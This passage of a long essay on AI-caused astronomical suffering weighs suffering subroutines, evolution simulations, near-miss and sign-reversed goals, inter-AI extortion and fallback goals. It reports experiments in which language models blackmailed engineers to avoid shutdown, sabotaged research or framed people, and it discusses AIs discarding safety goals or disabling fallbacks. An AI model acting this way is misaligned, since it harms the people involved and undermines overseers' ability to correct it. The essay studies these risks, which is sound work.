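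This reasoning doesn't extend to the full diffuse case. To avoid a total of −10^32, the same AI should be willing to wait up to 10^18 seconds, or about 30 billion years. A utilitarian AI might therefore tolerate suffering in its first wave of machines, but it would have an overwhelming reason to find a better design before making 10^35 of them. An AI that is indifferent to suffering, or concerned only with humans, is more dangerous because it would see no reason to wait at all.

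The number of workers could easily be large enough. A human has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fruit fly, so if a human-like digital mind uses 20 watts and energy use is proportional to the number of neurons, a fly-sized one uses about 0.00003 watts. A star like the Sun could power about 10^31 of them. If the Milky Way's 100 billion stars were all like the Sun, a ten-millionth of their output could power 10^35 fly-sized workers at once.

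### Would the workers' lives be bad?

Sotala and Gloor use psychologist Barbara Fredrickson's theory of emotions to argue that such workers might have negative emotions but few positive ones. On this theory, negative emotions prompt specific responses. Fear makes an animal flee, anger makes it attack, and disgust makes it get rid of something. Positive emotions prompt much broader behaviour, such as play, which gradually builds skills, strength and friendships. An AI in full control of its economy would want workers to respond quickly to particular problems, but might have no use for workers that build strength or friendships of their own.

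This is a reason to expect less joy and playfulness, but workers might still feel satisfied when they succeed. Sotala and Gloor allow that the AI would value skills that help a worker do its job. Tomasik expects such workers to enjoy working as hard as they can. He argues in the Center on Long-Term Risk's dialogue that people dislike exertion because our ancestors needed to save energy, whereas a robot built for one task would be designed to want to do exactly that. More sophisticated workers might find it mildly unpleasant to waste time or energy, for example by running down their batteries for no reward.

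If he is right, the suffering would be about as mild as in the diffuse case. A worker that usually succeeded could have a good life, and one that spent most of its time on fruitless searches could have a slightly bad one. But an indifferent AI would have no reason to keep suffering mild. If terror made a robot learn faster than slight unease, the AI would use terror. Bostrom has raised a similar worry that the most productive human-like digital workers might turn out to be anxious or unhappy. Enough such workers would amount to the concentrated case.

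As with insects, it might be impossible to tell from the workers' behaviour whether their lives were good or bad. Many AI systems learn by reinforcement: they receive a numerical reward for each action and come to favour actions with higher rewards. *What are suffering subroutines*, a page on Tomasik's website Reducing Suffering, points out that we may be able to add or subtract the same amount from every reward without changing what the system does. An agent choosing between rewards of +5 and +2 can behave just like one choosing between −1 and −4, so whether a reward is positive or negative may not show whether the agent feels pleasure or pain.

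The same difficulty arises with simple programs that don't learn. Tomasik considers a program that finds the shortest route between two points. It might be happy because it nearly always succeeds, or frustrated because it spends almost all of its running time without having found the route, although its best estimate keeps improving. He sees no clear way to choose among these interpretations, even for more sophisticated programs.

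An AI indifferent to suffering might not care whether the workers it built felt pleasure or discomfort. In the dialogue, an AI's research teams could feel small pleasures at each discovery, or live in constant discomfort that each discovery briefly relieved. Pearce calls the first arrangement "gradients of bliss", because the differences between greater and lesser pleasures provide all the motivation. If both designs worked equally well, an accident of engineering might determine whether the AI created an enormous good or an enormous evil. It is uncertain whether pleasure alone could motivate minds. In Reducing Suffering's *Why organisms feel both suffering and happiness*, Tomasik says he remains very confused about why animals have both feelings, and he doubts that our robot descendants would switch to pleasure alone out of kindness, even if it were possible.

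### Can simple programs feel anything?

The sceptic in the Center on Long-Term Risk's dialogue thinks the parts of an AI would be "dumb components of an unfeeling system". On this view, animals needed feelings because they competed with one another, but an AI's parts would all serve the same goal, and an efficient designer would remove wasteful competition among them. Tomasik answers that competition may be useful even inside a single system. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has suggested that the processes in a human brain compete with each other, and programmers already use algorithms that imitate natural selection. An AI working on a physics problem might set up rival research teams and give more computing power to the most successful.

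Tomasik also doubts that feeling requires competition. According to global workspace theory, many unconscious processes in the brain work in parallel, and a piece of information becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely among them. A computer model of the theory called LIDA repeats this cycle about ten times a second. Tomasik sees similar broadcasting in stock exchanges, which send each new price to thousands of trading programs, and in flight systems. He doesn't know whether these are conscious but thinks we should take the possibility seriously.

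That is a very generous reading of the theory. Even if consciousness in the brain depends on a global workspace, it doesn't follow that everything with a similar structure is conscious, as a footnote to the dialogue acknowledges. Stan Franklin, one of the managers of the LIDA project, thought an earlier version worked in some of the ways a conscious mind does but had no experiences. On this theory, large systems may also be more likely to be conscious than small ones. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel argues that a complex AI would need to share information widely among its parts to act coherently, so on such theories we should expect some of its states to be conscious. This is a reason to worry about the whole AI, but a small part might not broadcast any information.

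The philosopher Thomas Metzinger sets a stricter standard. He holds that a being can suffer only if:

- it is conscious;
- it experiences the suffering as its own;
- the experience feels bad;
- it cannot doubt the experience.

Many simple subagents would fail the second condition. Tomasik replies that a depressed person may feel that the whole world is bad without attributing the badness to themselves. He also rejects the fourth condition, because someone who steps on a sharp object may be unsure whether they feel pain, and that pain could still matter. These examples show that people can suffer in ways Metzinger's list excludes, but they don't show that a program with no sense of self could suffer, because both involve humans, who we already know can suffer.

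Sotala and Gloor point out that the simpler a program can be and still suffer, the more likely it is that an indifferent AI would run huge numbers of such programs. If suffering requires a particular kind of self-model, far fewer programs may suffer.

Tomasik treats consciousness as a matter of degree. In a paper on reinforcement learning, he suggests that some existing robots and learning programs may be marginally sentient. For a simple program, he would multiply the importance of a mental state by how plausibly the program can be said to have it. Reducing Suffering gives the example of an enemy in a video game. Seriously frustrating the goals of a sophisticated agent might have a value of −100, but the enemy barely has goals. If killing it counts as seriously frustrating an agent's goals only to a degree of one in 100,000, the killing has a value of −0.001.

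That is the same value as an insect's life in the diffuse case, but the insect is assumed to have a slightly bad life, whereas the game character's value comes from a severe harm that hardly applies to it. Someone who thinks that only severe suffering counts would have to decide whether a very faint resemblance to severe suffering counts at all.

Such minds are also hard to count. A research team in the dialogue might contain workers, and each worker's mind might contain smaller competing processes. There may be millions of minds if we count only teams, but trillions if we count every process. Shiller's 2026 forecast of digital minds would probably leave out most of these small components, because it counts systems with traits such as agency and personality.

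The evidence for feeling in simple programs is much weaker than the evidence for feeling in insects. Bees and crickets have nervous systems that evolved alongside ours, and experimenters can compare their reactions with those of other animals. A program that protects a damaged part may do so only because someone programmed it to.

### Simulations of evolution

Mind crime is harm done to conscious beings inside a computation. Bostrom's example is an AI that creates detailed simulations of people to study human psychology, then destroys them. An AI could also simulate the history of life, and most of the animals in it would be insects or similarly small.

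An AI might want to know how likely it is to meet another civilisation and what that civilisation would be like. According to Sotala and Gloor, it might run simulations of evolution to find the "Great Filter", whatever makes spacefaring civilisations rare. Each run would show only one way evolution could go, so the AI might simulate many planets and starting conditions. Tomasik adds that scientists might explore organisms that could have evolved but never did, and that rival AIs might simulate many possible battles in detail.

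The animals would suffer as much as real ones if the simulation reproduced whatever makes real animals feel. DiGiovanni points out that the AI might leave their suffering in place to save effort or to keep the simulation accurate. An antelope that didn't mind being eaten would behave differently, and its species would evolve differently.

Earth has had about 4 × 10^27 insect lives, so 25 million complete reruns of its history would contain as many insects as the diffuse case. If each simulated insect used as little energy as a fly-sized worker, a star like the Sun could supply enough energy for all of them in about 9,000 years. The AI would also need energy to simulate plants, weather and other animals. But even if this made the total a million times higher, the Milky Way's stars could supply it within a few months.

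Far fewer human-like minds would suffer in this way. About 10^11 people have lived on Earth, so 25 million reruns that reached the present would include about 2.5 × 10^18 people. It would take 10^19 reruns to reach the 10^30 minds of the concentrated case, and most of the people in them would not be in constant torment. Simulations of evolution would therefore reach the scale of the diffuse case long before that of the concentrated one, although fish, birds and mammals in them could also suffer severely.

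The simulations might also be too coarse to contain any minds. Biologists often predict how many fish a lake will hold by using equations, and the equations don't hurt any fish. An AI could do the same for insects, or simulate a small sample in detail and estimate the rest:

| Share of insects simulated in detail | Reruns needed for 10^35 insect lives |
|---|---|
| All | 25 million |
| One in a million | 25 trillion |
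| None | No number would be enough |

Even 25 trillion reruns would be only about 250 for each star in the Milky Way, so the diffuse case could arise even from a small sample. But the AI might not need to simulate any insects. If the hardest step towards a civilisation was the origin of life, for example, the AI could stop each simulation long before animals appeared.

In the Center on Long-Term Risk's dialogue, the sceptic suggests that mathematics might replace much of this trial and error. Tomasik thinks this is possible but finds it hard to imagine for questions that depend on very specific data. In either case, adding detail takes more computation, so even an AI that doesn't care whether the insects suffer has no reason to simulate their feelings unless those feelings affect the answer it wants.

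Efficiency can therefore reduce suffering as well as cause it. Sotala and Gloor report a similar argument by Ben West, who says that people are usually "not evil, just lazy". People might close factory farms, for example, if growing meat from cells became cheaper.

### Real insects on other planets

Of these routes, spreading real ecosystems most literally matches the case of vast numbers of mildly negative lives. It doesn't depend on whether programs can feel, but we would still need to know whether insects can and whether their lives are bad. The animals would suffer in the same ways as wild animals on Earth.

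A misaligned AI would gain very little from spreading wildlife to other planets. A paperclip maximiser, for example, has no use for forests and would do better to turn a planet into machines. Tomasik thinks AI could turn close to 100% of planets into computers, whereas far fewer could support life. If a planet already had wild animals, the AI would probably kill them, which would end their suffering.

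Terraforming, or making a planet more like Earth, is also slow. Tomasik estimates it would take thousands to hundreds of thousands of years, if it is possible at all. He expected human-level digital intelligence within a few hundred years at most, and AI has since advanced much faster than any plan to terraform Mars. Digital minds don't need air or soil, so the main reason to terraform might disappear before anyone could fill a planet with insects.

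The danger is greater if AI shares human values than if it is indifferent to them. Many people love wild nature for its own sake, even though animals suffer in it. DiGiovanni points out that simulated forests might not satisfy them. An AI that served such people, and cared more about species and landscapes than about individual animals, might spread life to many planets. This is close to Sotala and Gloor's first condition, since the AI would share a real human value but have little concern for the insects.

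Writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor argue that even if each particular route to astronomical suffering is unlikely, the chance that at least one of them happens may be fairly high. Ten independent routes with a 10% probability each would give about a 65% chance of at least one. But the routes through digital workers and simulations are not independent, because both depend on whether programs can feel. If there is only a 20% chance that they can, the chance that any digital route leads to suffering can't exceed 20%, however many such routes we imagine.

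### Happy minds

The processes that produce suffering minds could also produce happy ones. Shulman replied to the dialogue that there can be "smiling happy subroutines too", and suggested speaking of sentient subroutines instead. Althaus and Gloor accept this in a footnote to their paper for the Center on Long-Term Risk, but still expect the bad by-products to matter more, for two reasons.

An AI that arranges matter without regard to feelings is more likely to create something terrible by accident than something we would value highly, for two reasons. First, many people give at least somewhat more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness. Second, the things we value are complicated. Many people would not care much about an isolated mind that enjoyed a few seconds of intense happiness with no life before or after it, but they would care about a similar mind in agony.

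This second argument applies better to severe suffering than to vast numbers of mildly negative lives. If we dismiss an isolated moment of happiness because it isn't part of a meaningful life, we might also dismiss an isolated moment of slight discomfort. And someone who simply adds up pleasure and pain would count the few seconds of happiness in full.

Shulman has made a more general argument against expecting suffering to outweigh happiness. Suppose a civilisation built some hardware to produce as much pleasure as possible per unit of energy, and other hardware to produce as much pain as possible. He expects the two to be equally efficient, by symmetry. Either could produce far more feeling per unit of energy than ordinary minds do, so even a slight preference for pleasure could make total pleasure exceed total suffering. For example, if the pleasure hardware produced 1,000 units of pleasure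 per joule, and ordinary workers suffered at one unit per joule, a civilisation that used 1% of its energy on that hardware and 99% on workers would have about ten times as much pleasure as suffering.

But someone would have to want to create the pleasure. Sotala and Gloor say that the argument makes a surplus of suffering unlikely unless a single power without compassion prevents anyone from creating optimised happiness. An indifferent AI in control of everything would be such a power, because it would use all the available energy for its own goal, even if it did not dislike happiness. The argument is more reassuring about a future with many independent powers, at least some of them benevolent, though these powers could also threaten one another with suffering.

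Knutsson (2017) questions whether it makes sense to compare the energy efficiency of pleasure and pain. To say whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient, for example, we would first need to know what counts as one unit of each. One proposal is to use the smallest difference in pleasure or pain that a being can notice. But a machine might go through many barely noticeable steps without suffering especially badly, so we might be measuring the wrong thing. He also notes that machines for producing pain could be cheaper to build than machines for producing pleasure, even if both used energy equally well when running.

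The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to the evolutionary asymmetry objection* raises a further doubt about the symmetry. On some Epicurean views, the greatest possible pleasure is the complete absence of pain. If so, no pleasure corresponds to extreme suffering. This would matter a great deal for the concentrated case, but less for slightly frustrated workers and hungry insects, who are far from either extreme. Even if Shulman's symmetry held, we could infer little about these minds from it, because it concerns hardware designed to produce feelings, and their feelings would be a by-product.

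Even a very good future could contain many such by-products. Reducing Suffering describes a paradise where simulated people never consciously suffer, but smaller processes in their minds or in the machines running them do. This paradise might contain more suffering subroutines than galaxies of paperclip factories would, because simulating human brains could require more sophisticated components than running factories does. An indifferent AI might still produce as many suffering processes if it also ran simulations of evolution.

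### Widening moral concern

One possible remedy is to persuade more people to care about animals and digital minds, so that the people who shape AI and the settlement of space take them into account. In *Longtermism and Animals* (2026), Browning and Veit observe that almost all writing on longtermism, the view that we should give great weight to the long-term future, is about humans. *Animals and Longtermism* argues that longtermists should consider several ways the future could be very bad for other animals.

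This would help most if an AI followed human values but those values covered only humans. Its makers could ask it to avoid suffering in its workers, to leave animals out of its simulations and not to spread wildlife. If pleasant and unpleasant designs worked equally well, even slight concern might be enough. But more generous human values would not help if the AI was indifferent because its makers had failed to give it their values. Wider concern can therefore add to work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, but cannot replace it. Alignment alone would not be enough either. DiGiovanni warns that an AI with ordinary human values might be especially inclined to spread sentient life without preventing its suffering.

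Concern for more kinds of beings could also backfire. People who came to value insects or digital minds might want to create more of them. Suppose a civilisation planned to create 10^30 minds, of which 1%, or 10^28, would have net negative lives. If greater concern cut that share to 0.1% but led people to create 100 times as many minds, 10^29 would have net negative lives, ten times as many. An AI trained to care about more kinds of beings might also do more damage if a mistake in its training reversed what it wanted for them.

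These dangers are a reason to promote the specific concern that no being should have a life worse than nothing, rather than a general enthusiasm for sentient life. Not everyone would need to share this concern. Tomasik proposes that people who worry about suffering offer to support space settlement in exchange for safeguards, such as promises not to spread wildlife or run simulations full of suffering. Those who want to settle space might readily agree, because most of their plans don't depend on either.

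Research could make such safeguards more precise. Sotala and Gloor recommend studying which biological processes and algorithms produce suffering, so that designers know what to avoid. Reducing Suffering suggests that, until we know more, people who give more weight to suffering than to happiness have a reason to favour fewer and less sentient subroutines. People who weigh the two equally would first want to know whether the subroutines were happy.

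## How an AI with nearly right values, or in conflict, could cause severe suffering

A paperclip maximiser has no interest in people, so any suffering it causes comes from the workers it builds and the simulations it runs. An AI that valued human-like minds would fill its territory with them. If it was slightly wrong about what was good for them, the result could resemble the concentrated case, with 10^30 human-like minds suffering severely. Threats and deliberate cruelty could also cause suffering like this.

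### Near misses

A near miss is an AI whose goals are almost what people intended but contain an error that makes the result very bad. In an essay on his website Reducing Suffering, Tomasik imagines that people ask an AI to create as many happy creatures as possible. The AI slightly misunderstands what a happy mind is, so it fills the universe with brains that are a little abnormal and suffer from depression, anxiety or schizophrenia.

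Bostrom calls this kind of outcome "flawed realization". Sotala and Gloor suggest that it could happen if an AI learned human values but gave some of them the wrong weight. In Victorian London, some people opposed anaesthetics in childbirth because a half-conscious woman might have "improper" dreams. An AI that gave too much weight to propriety might put it ahead of relieving pain.

The AI might cause severe suffering even without making a mistake. *The moral blind spot in AI governance* warns that an AI aligned with our present values could make our moral blind spots permanent.

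The table compares several AIs that each control 100,000 stars, enough for 10^30 human-like minds. The values are invented.

| The AI's goal | What it creates | Value of each life | Simple total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 10^30 happy minds | +1 | +10^30 |
| Slightly wrong | 10^30 minds with severe depression | −1 | −10^30 |
| Reversed | 10^30 minds in torment | −100 | −10^32 |
| Unrelated | Paperclips and machines that feel nothing | – | 0 |
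| Unrelated | Paperclips and 10^35 slightly unhappy workers | −0.001 | −10^32 |

If the paperclip machines feel nothing, the AI with the slightly wrong goal does far more harm than the one that ignores minds altogether, but the order may change if the machines can feel. The future in the last row has the same numbers as the diffuse case, and its simple total is a hundred times worse than that of the depressed minds. Someone who counts only severe suffering would still prefer it to either of the futures with suffering human-like minds.

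Tomasik doesn't claim that near misses are worse overall. An AI with a faulty idea of happiness might still know enough to prevent anyone from being tortured or eaten alive, whereas nothing in a paperclip maximiser's goal would rule out simulating either. Many near-miss AIs might also misunderstand what makes a mind sentient, and so create far fewer sentient minds than an AI that understood us perfectly.

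He gives a present-day example of good intentions that backfire. Some Buddhist groups buy captive birds to release them, so hunters trap birds to sell to them, and sometimes catch the same birds again after they are released. If people didn't care about animals, nobody would trap birds for this purpose. People can notice this problem and stop buying the birds, but a similar mistake might be impossible to correct once an AI controlled a galaxy.

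### Could alignment research make near misses more likely?

The risk of a near miss is highest when attempts to give AI human values partly succeed. If nobody tried, there would be almost no risk, because the AI's goals would be nowhere near ours, and perfect alignment would also remove the risk. Tomasik compares this to the Laffer curve in economics, on which a government raises no revenue from a tax rate of either 0% or 100%. More alignment research could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on which side of the peak we are on.

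Suppose more research raised the chance of success from 20% to 50%, and the chance of a near miss from 1% to 3%. All other outcomes are worth 0, and success is worth +10^30, as in the table. If a near miss means depressed minds, the research is clearly worthwhile:

0.30 × 10^30 − 0.02 × 10^30 = +2.8 × 10^29

If a near miss means minds in torment, the research does harm on average:

0.30 × 10^30 − 0.02 × 10^32 = −1.7 × 10^30

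The research breaks even when each life in a near miss is worth −15. Someone who gives extra weight to severe suffering would set the break-even point closer to zero. Tomasik thinks people worried about near misses can probably achieve more by studying how to avoid them than by trying to increase or reduce alignment research in general. That seems sensible, since companies will try to make their AI systems do what they want anyway.

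### Reversed goals

In the most extreme near miss, an AI's goal is the exact opposite of ours. Suppose an AI chooses whichever possible future scores highest on a formula that represents human values. The formula gives +1 to a flourishing future, 0 to a future of paperclips and −100 to one of torment, so the AI chooses the flourishing future. If an error puts a minus sign in front of the formula, the scores become −1, 0 and +100, and the AI chooses torment.

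The better the AI understands our values, the worse the result. Classical and negative utilitarians would fare equally badly, because both rank the same future last. If people had taught the AI to care about insects, it would torment insects too. That future could combine the vast numbers of the diffuse case with the severity of the concentrated one, if insects can suffer that much.

Small errors sometimes reverse the meaning of a message. In 2016, John Podesta, the chairman of Hillary Clinton's presidential campaign, received a fraudulent email. An aide asked the campaign's IT staff about it, and one of them, Charles Delavan, replied that it was "legitimate". He later said he had meant to type "illegitimate". Hackers got into Podesta's account. A reply of gibberish would have done no harm.

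OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes a similar case in the training of a language model. Researchers were using people's ratings to teach a model to continue text in a particular style, such as a positive tone. A change to the code flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to produce what people rated worst. This would usually have led to gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty meant to keep the text natural, and the output remained fluent. The raters were told to give sexually explicit text very low scores, so the model soon produced nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

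*Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, an online discussion, considers whether such an error could cause a fate worse than death on an astronomical scale. One participant put the chance at less than one in a million for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, arguing that with a reversed reward it would probably fail to learn anything useful, and its makers would switch it off long before it could deceive them. After hearing this argument, another participant lowered their estimate from about one in 3,000 to about one in 30,000, but gave more weight to the error having already happened once at a major AI company.

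The low estimate depends on the AI being trained from scratch. The model in the 2019 accident had already learned to write before OpenAI began training it on people's ratings, which helps explain why it could produce fluent text that people hated. The first participant agreed that a reversal would be more plausible if developers inserted a goal into an AI that was already very capable, but doubted that they would build one that way. Current language models fall between these cases. They learn a great deal before developers train them to behave well, but they have no single formula for human values whose sign could change. The accident is good evidence that such bugs happen, but much weaker evidence that one could go unnoticed in testing and end up controlling a powerful AI's behavior.

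### Keeping AI designs away from the worst outcomes

Error-checking and independent copies of the goal would catch many reversals. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Separation from hyperexistential risk*, proposes going further and designing AI so that no simple error could make it seek torment.

He first considers a decoy. Developers could add a term to the AI's goal that makes it regard some harmless event as the worst possible outcome, such as a certain string of characters appearing on a piece of paper. If the sign of the goal flipped, the AI would cover the universe with these pieces of paper, which would be no worse than covering it with paperclips. Likewise, anyone who wanted to threaten the AI would threaten to make these pieces of paper.

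Yudkowsky thinks the decoy would fail. The AI would realise that people would make such paper only because its goal singled it out. It could therefore prevent the paper from being made by leaving that term out of its successor's goal. A decoy based on something that would happen occasionally anyway might last longer, but developers would have to weight it carefully so that the AI didn't devote all its efforts to preventing it.

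His preferred solution is to build an early AI that performs limited tasks without a complete description of human values, especially of what we consider worse than death. It would avoid all large effects that its operators hadn't approved. If people trained it on examples of bad outcomes, they could label both death and torment simply as "bad". Reversing its goal might then make it destructive, but wouldn't direct it towards torment.

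Yudkowsky argues that an AI powerful enough to save the world will always be fairly close to one that could destroy it, because many different errors lead to destruction. Far fewer errors lead to torment, so it should be easier to avoid. But his way of avoiding it also requires developers not to try to teach an early AI everything humans value, which could make the AI less useful. Even a task-based AI might learn about human suffering in detail from its training text. Language models already contain a lot of information about what people fear, so developers may now be able to keep the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals but not out of its knowledge.

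Tomasik's version of the problem is especially hard for people who want to minimise suffering. If the future will by default contain a millionth of the suffering that is physically possible, an AI that shares their concern can at best remove that millionth, whereas an AI with the reversed goal would create nearly all the rest. Giving an AI this concern would then do more harm than good on average if the risk of reversal were more than about one in a million. Tomasik calls the calculation simplistic and has no settled view. He suspects that concern for suffering is valuable among people who study such questions, but is less sure about writing it explicitly into an AI's goals.

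### Threats

An AI could also create suffering to pressure someone who cares about preventing it. Suppose AI A aims to prevent suffering and AI B aims to have as many stars as possible. B demands a galaxy of 100 billion stars and threatens to use 100,000 of its own stars to torment 10^30 minds if A refuses. B doesn't care about the minds and would leave them alone if A gave in.

If *p* is the chance that A gives in, and the only cost of carrying out the threat is the use of B's stars, the threat pays on average when

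*p* × 10^11 > (1 − *p*) × 10^5

This is true if *p* is more than about one in a million. So A's disposition to refuse threats deters B only if B is almost certain that A will refuse. If A could retaliate, B would stand to lose more by making the threat and would need a better chance of success.

Once A has refused, B gains nothing directly from tormenting anyone, but it might do so to make its later threats believable, or because it had committed itself in advance to carrying out the threat. Both sides would have preferred a deal. DiGiovanni points out that this is also true of many human wars, and that very intelligent AIs could fail to agree for similar reasons. Each might be unsure what the other was willing to do, or they might have different but reasonable ideas of a fair division.

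Researchers in cooperative AI look for ways to prevent such failures. For instance, an AI might let others inspect some of its plans so that they wouldn't gamble on its giving in. Baumann has proposed "surrogate goals", which would make an AI care about some harmless thing as much as it cares about what others might threaten. An extortionist could then target the harmless thing instead. This resembles the decoy that Yudkowsky rejected and faces the same objection, that the AI may have a reason to get rid of the added goal. It would have less reason if it understood that the goal protected what it really cared about.

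### Cruel people and groups

An AI that obeys its owner perfectly is dangerous if the owner is cruel. Sotala and Gloor mention the Roman games, in which some gladiators were convicted criminals, as a reminder that whole societies have enjoyed watching people suffer. With advanced technology, a state could keep prisoners alive and in pain indefinitely, or a sadist could heal victims after every injury and injure them again. Organised groups have also let their members be cruel. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, for example, punished dissent with rituals that amounted to torture.

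The same danger could arise from a seemingly generous plan in which the first superintelligent AI gives every living person a planet or a galaxy to rule without restrictions. Sotala and Gloor think this would practically guarantee widespread cruelty. With about eight billion people and perhaps 20 billion galaxies within reach, each person could have two or three. Someone who used only a millionth of one galaxy for torment could produce the concentrated case. A single rule against torment, enforced everywhere, would prevent this while leaving people free in almost every other respect.

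DiGiovanni warns that progress in alignment could help malevolent people by giving them a more obedient tool. AI companies should therefore protect their systems against theft and make sure no one inside the company can take control of them alone.

An AI might also become cruel or vengeful. If developers train many AIs in competition with one another, those willing to harm their rivals may sometimes do better, much as evolution can favour spite. Models can also imitate the vengefulness in human writing. DiGiovanni cites Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which showed signs of vengefulness in 2023. The chatbot was probably only imitating, but a powerful agent that imitated vengeance could do as much damage as one that felt it.

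### Would a misaligned AI keep anyone around to suffer?

A LessWrong user who thought that thinly spread suffering breaks no one also doubted that most of these routes are likely. The user argued that an AI pursues whatever best satisfies its goals, which for most goals won't involve humans. Developers would have to nearly succeed, and then fail in a particular way, to create a future full of suffering people. The user also argued that an aligned AI would reason well enough not to give in to threats, so nobody would gain by making them.

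The first point is strong for a goal picked at random from all possible goals, since nearly all of them would be like making paperclips. But developers train AI on human writing and try to give it human values, so their failures may be much closer to those values than a random goal would be. The user conceded part of this, saying that a future of moderate suffering becomes more likely as alignment improves. The suffering minds also needn't be humans from Earth, since an AI that wanted company, workers or hostages could make new minds.

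A policy of refusing to give in to threats removes most of the reason to make them, but only if others know about the policy and believe it. In the example with the two AIs, a one-in-a-million doubt was enough to make the threat worthwhile. An aligned AI may be able to remove such doubts by proving how it makes decisions, although nobody has shown that rival superintelligent AIs could always do this.

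### What training does to the values of current models

Experiments on language models offer some evidence about whether training produces partly right values. In a case study Anthropic published in 2025, models from several companies faced fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues investigated why Anthropic's Claude models had done this and how to prevent it.

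They mostly gave further training to Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, models that had done their basic learning before Anthropic published the dilemmas and so couldn't have known about them. One set of tests gave the model opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour for Sonnet 4 after different kinds of training. (A token is a word or part of a word.)

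| Further training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| 30 million tokens of examples in which an AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 15% |
| A similar amount, with the AI also explaining its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| 85 million tokens of examples with reasons | About 1% |
| 3 million tokens of advice to people facing ethical dilemmas | About 1% |

Training on the advice examples worked as well as 28 times as much training on dilemmas like those in the test, even though a person faced the dilemma in the advice examples. It also improved behaviour more on a broader set of checks. The quality of the answers mattered a lot. When the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote the answers to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

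In another experiment, documents about those values, together with stories of AIs behaving well, reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The model also misbehaved more often when the AI in the dilemma had a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues conclude that because their earlier training consisted almost entirely of ordinary conversations, a model that had to act on its own tended to fall back on what it had learned about AIs elsewhere, including from science fiction.

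This looks like partial alignment, with good behaviour in familiar situations and worse behaviour elsewhere. Similarly, training on dilemmas like those in the test reduced misbehaviour on the test but not on separate automated audits. Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Sonnet 4.5, which received such training, almost never used blackmail in the test but misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations very different from the test.

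In emergent misalignment, extra training on one narrow, harmful task makes a model behave badly on many unrelated questions, though more on some than on others. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for the causes. They varied the training schedule but found no convincing example of a model that learned the narrow task just as well while staying better aligned in general. The model's internal activity before the narrow training helped predict its scores on particular questions afterwards. The training also changed that activity in similar ways for the narrow task and the test questions.

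These results suggest that the narrow training changes something the model also uses elsewhere. They don't show a clean reversal of its values, which would make it behave badly in every situation. It would be worrying if bad behaviour spread more easily than good, but Zhang and colleagues' experiments differ too much from Anthropic's to show whether it does. The advice on ethical dilemmas shows that good behaviour can spread too.

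These experiments tell us only a little about superintelligent AI. A near miss on the scale of a galaxy requires an AI that pursues one flawed goal consistently, whereas current models can behave differently when a character is renamed. The tests measure what models do in invented situations, and a model that blackmails someone to avoid being shut down isn't trying to make that person suffer. The experiments are therefore much stronger evidence for the worry that training instils values incompletely than for the worry about reversed goals.

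*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, by an Anthropic researcher, describes most current language models as "pretty well aligned" but says the larger problem is unsolved. *Alignment is not solved* is more hopeful. It argues that if humans could work out how to align a superintelligent AI, an AI researcher of human ability could too, and notes that by the end of 2025 Claude was writing almost all of the research code on Anthropic's alignment team. AI researchers could speed up alignment work enormously, but they could also pass on small errors in their own values to their successors unless people can check what they produce.

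### Fallback goals

It may be easier to prevent an AI from creating a terrible future than to make it create an ideal one. Sotala and Gloor therefore recommend research on fallback goals. The AI would have an ambitious main goal and a simpler second goal that would take over if the first failed certain safety tests. The second goal might be to do very little, which would give people more time to solve the alignment problem.

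Developers would have to choose tests that people with different values could accept, and make sure the fallback took over at the right moment. An AI with nearly right values might pass the tests, since it could have a slightly wrong idea of happiness and sincerely report that everyone was happy. An AI with a reversed goal might disable the fallback, unless developers kept it separate from the goal it was meant to replace.

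Sotala and Gloor point out that an obvious choice for the second goal, reducing suffering, would invite extortion. If several powerful AIs existed, the others could try to control the one with this goal by creating suffering or threatening to do so. Changing a single sign would also turn an explicit goal of reducing suffering into a goal of increasing it.

A fallback goal that ignored suffering would avoid both problems, but an AI pursuing an ambitious goal of this kind might still create workers that suffer or run harmful simulations. The safest fallback is probably a small task that needs few resources, such as keeping existing systems running until people intervene. An extortionist would then have little to threaten. However, the AI could not stop other AIs from causing suffering, so this fallback would be a poor safeguard if a hostile AI already existed.

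### How likely are these routes?

Suffering as a by-product needs the fewest unusual conditions. An AI has to be powerful and indifferent, and some of its workers or simulated animals have to be able to feel. Each of the other routes needs something more specific:

| Route | What has to happen | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| By-product | An indifferent AI uses minds that can suffer | Its machines may feel nothing |
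| Near miss | Alignment nearly succeeds, and the error makes lives bad | Most errors may leave no minds, or fairly happy ones |
| Threats | Powerful agents fail to agree, and one carries out its threat | Both sides lose if this happens |
| Cruelty | A cruel person or group gains lasting control | Most people would resist, and few want suffering on this scale |
| Reversed goal | An AI understands human values and pursues their opposite | Developers would probably notice |

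DiGiovanni accepts that the worst s-risks seem much less likely than human extinction, partly because most intelligent agents want something other than suffering. One participant in an early LessWrong discussion guessed that s-risks were about a hundred times less likely than extinction, and considered conflict the most plausible cause of deliberately created suffering. These are personal judgements, but it makes sense to rank conflict above an agent that wants the exact opposite of human values, because wars and threats have been common throughout history and nobody has ever built a powerful agent of that kind.

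The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* argues that s-risks are probable enough to matter, because they could come about in many separate ways, most of which extend forces that have already caused great suffering, such as tyranny and indifference. This is a good argument for taking s-risks seriously as a group. It gives much less reason to worry about an AI with a reversed goal, because that risk has no such history and the existence of factory farming doesn't make it more probable.

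An AI that wants suffering could matter even if it is unlikely, because it would devote everything to causing suffering. A ten-millionth of the Milky Way's energy could power the 10^35 slightly unhappy workers of the diffuse case, for a simple total of −10^32. A reversed AI could use all of the galaxy's energy to torment 10^36 human-like minds, for a total of −10^38. If the first outcome has a 1% chance, the second contributes more expected suffering as long as its chance exceeds one in 100 million.

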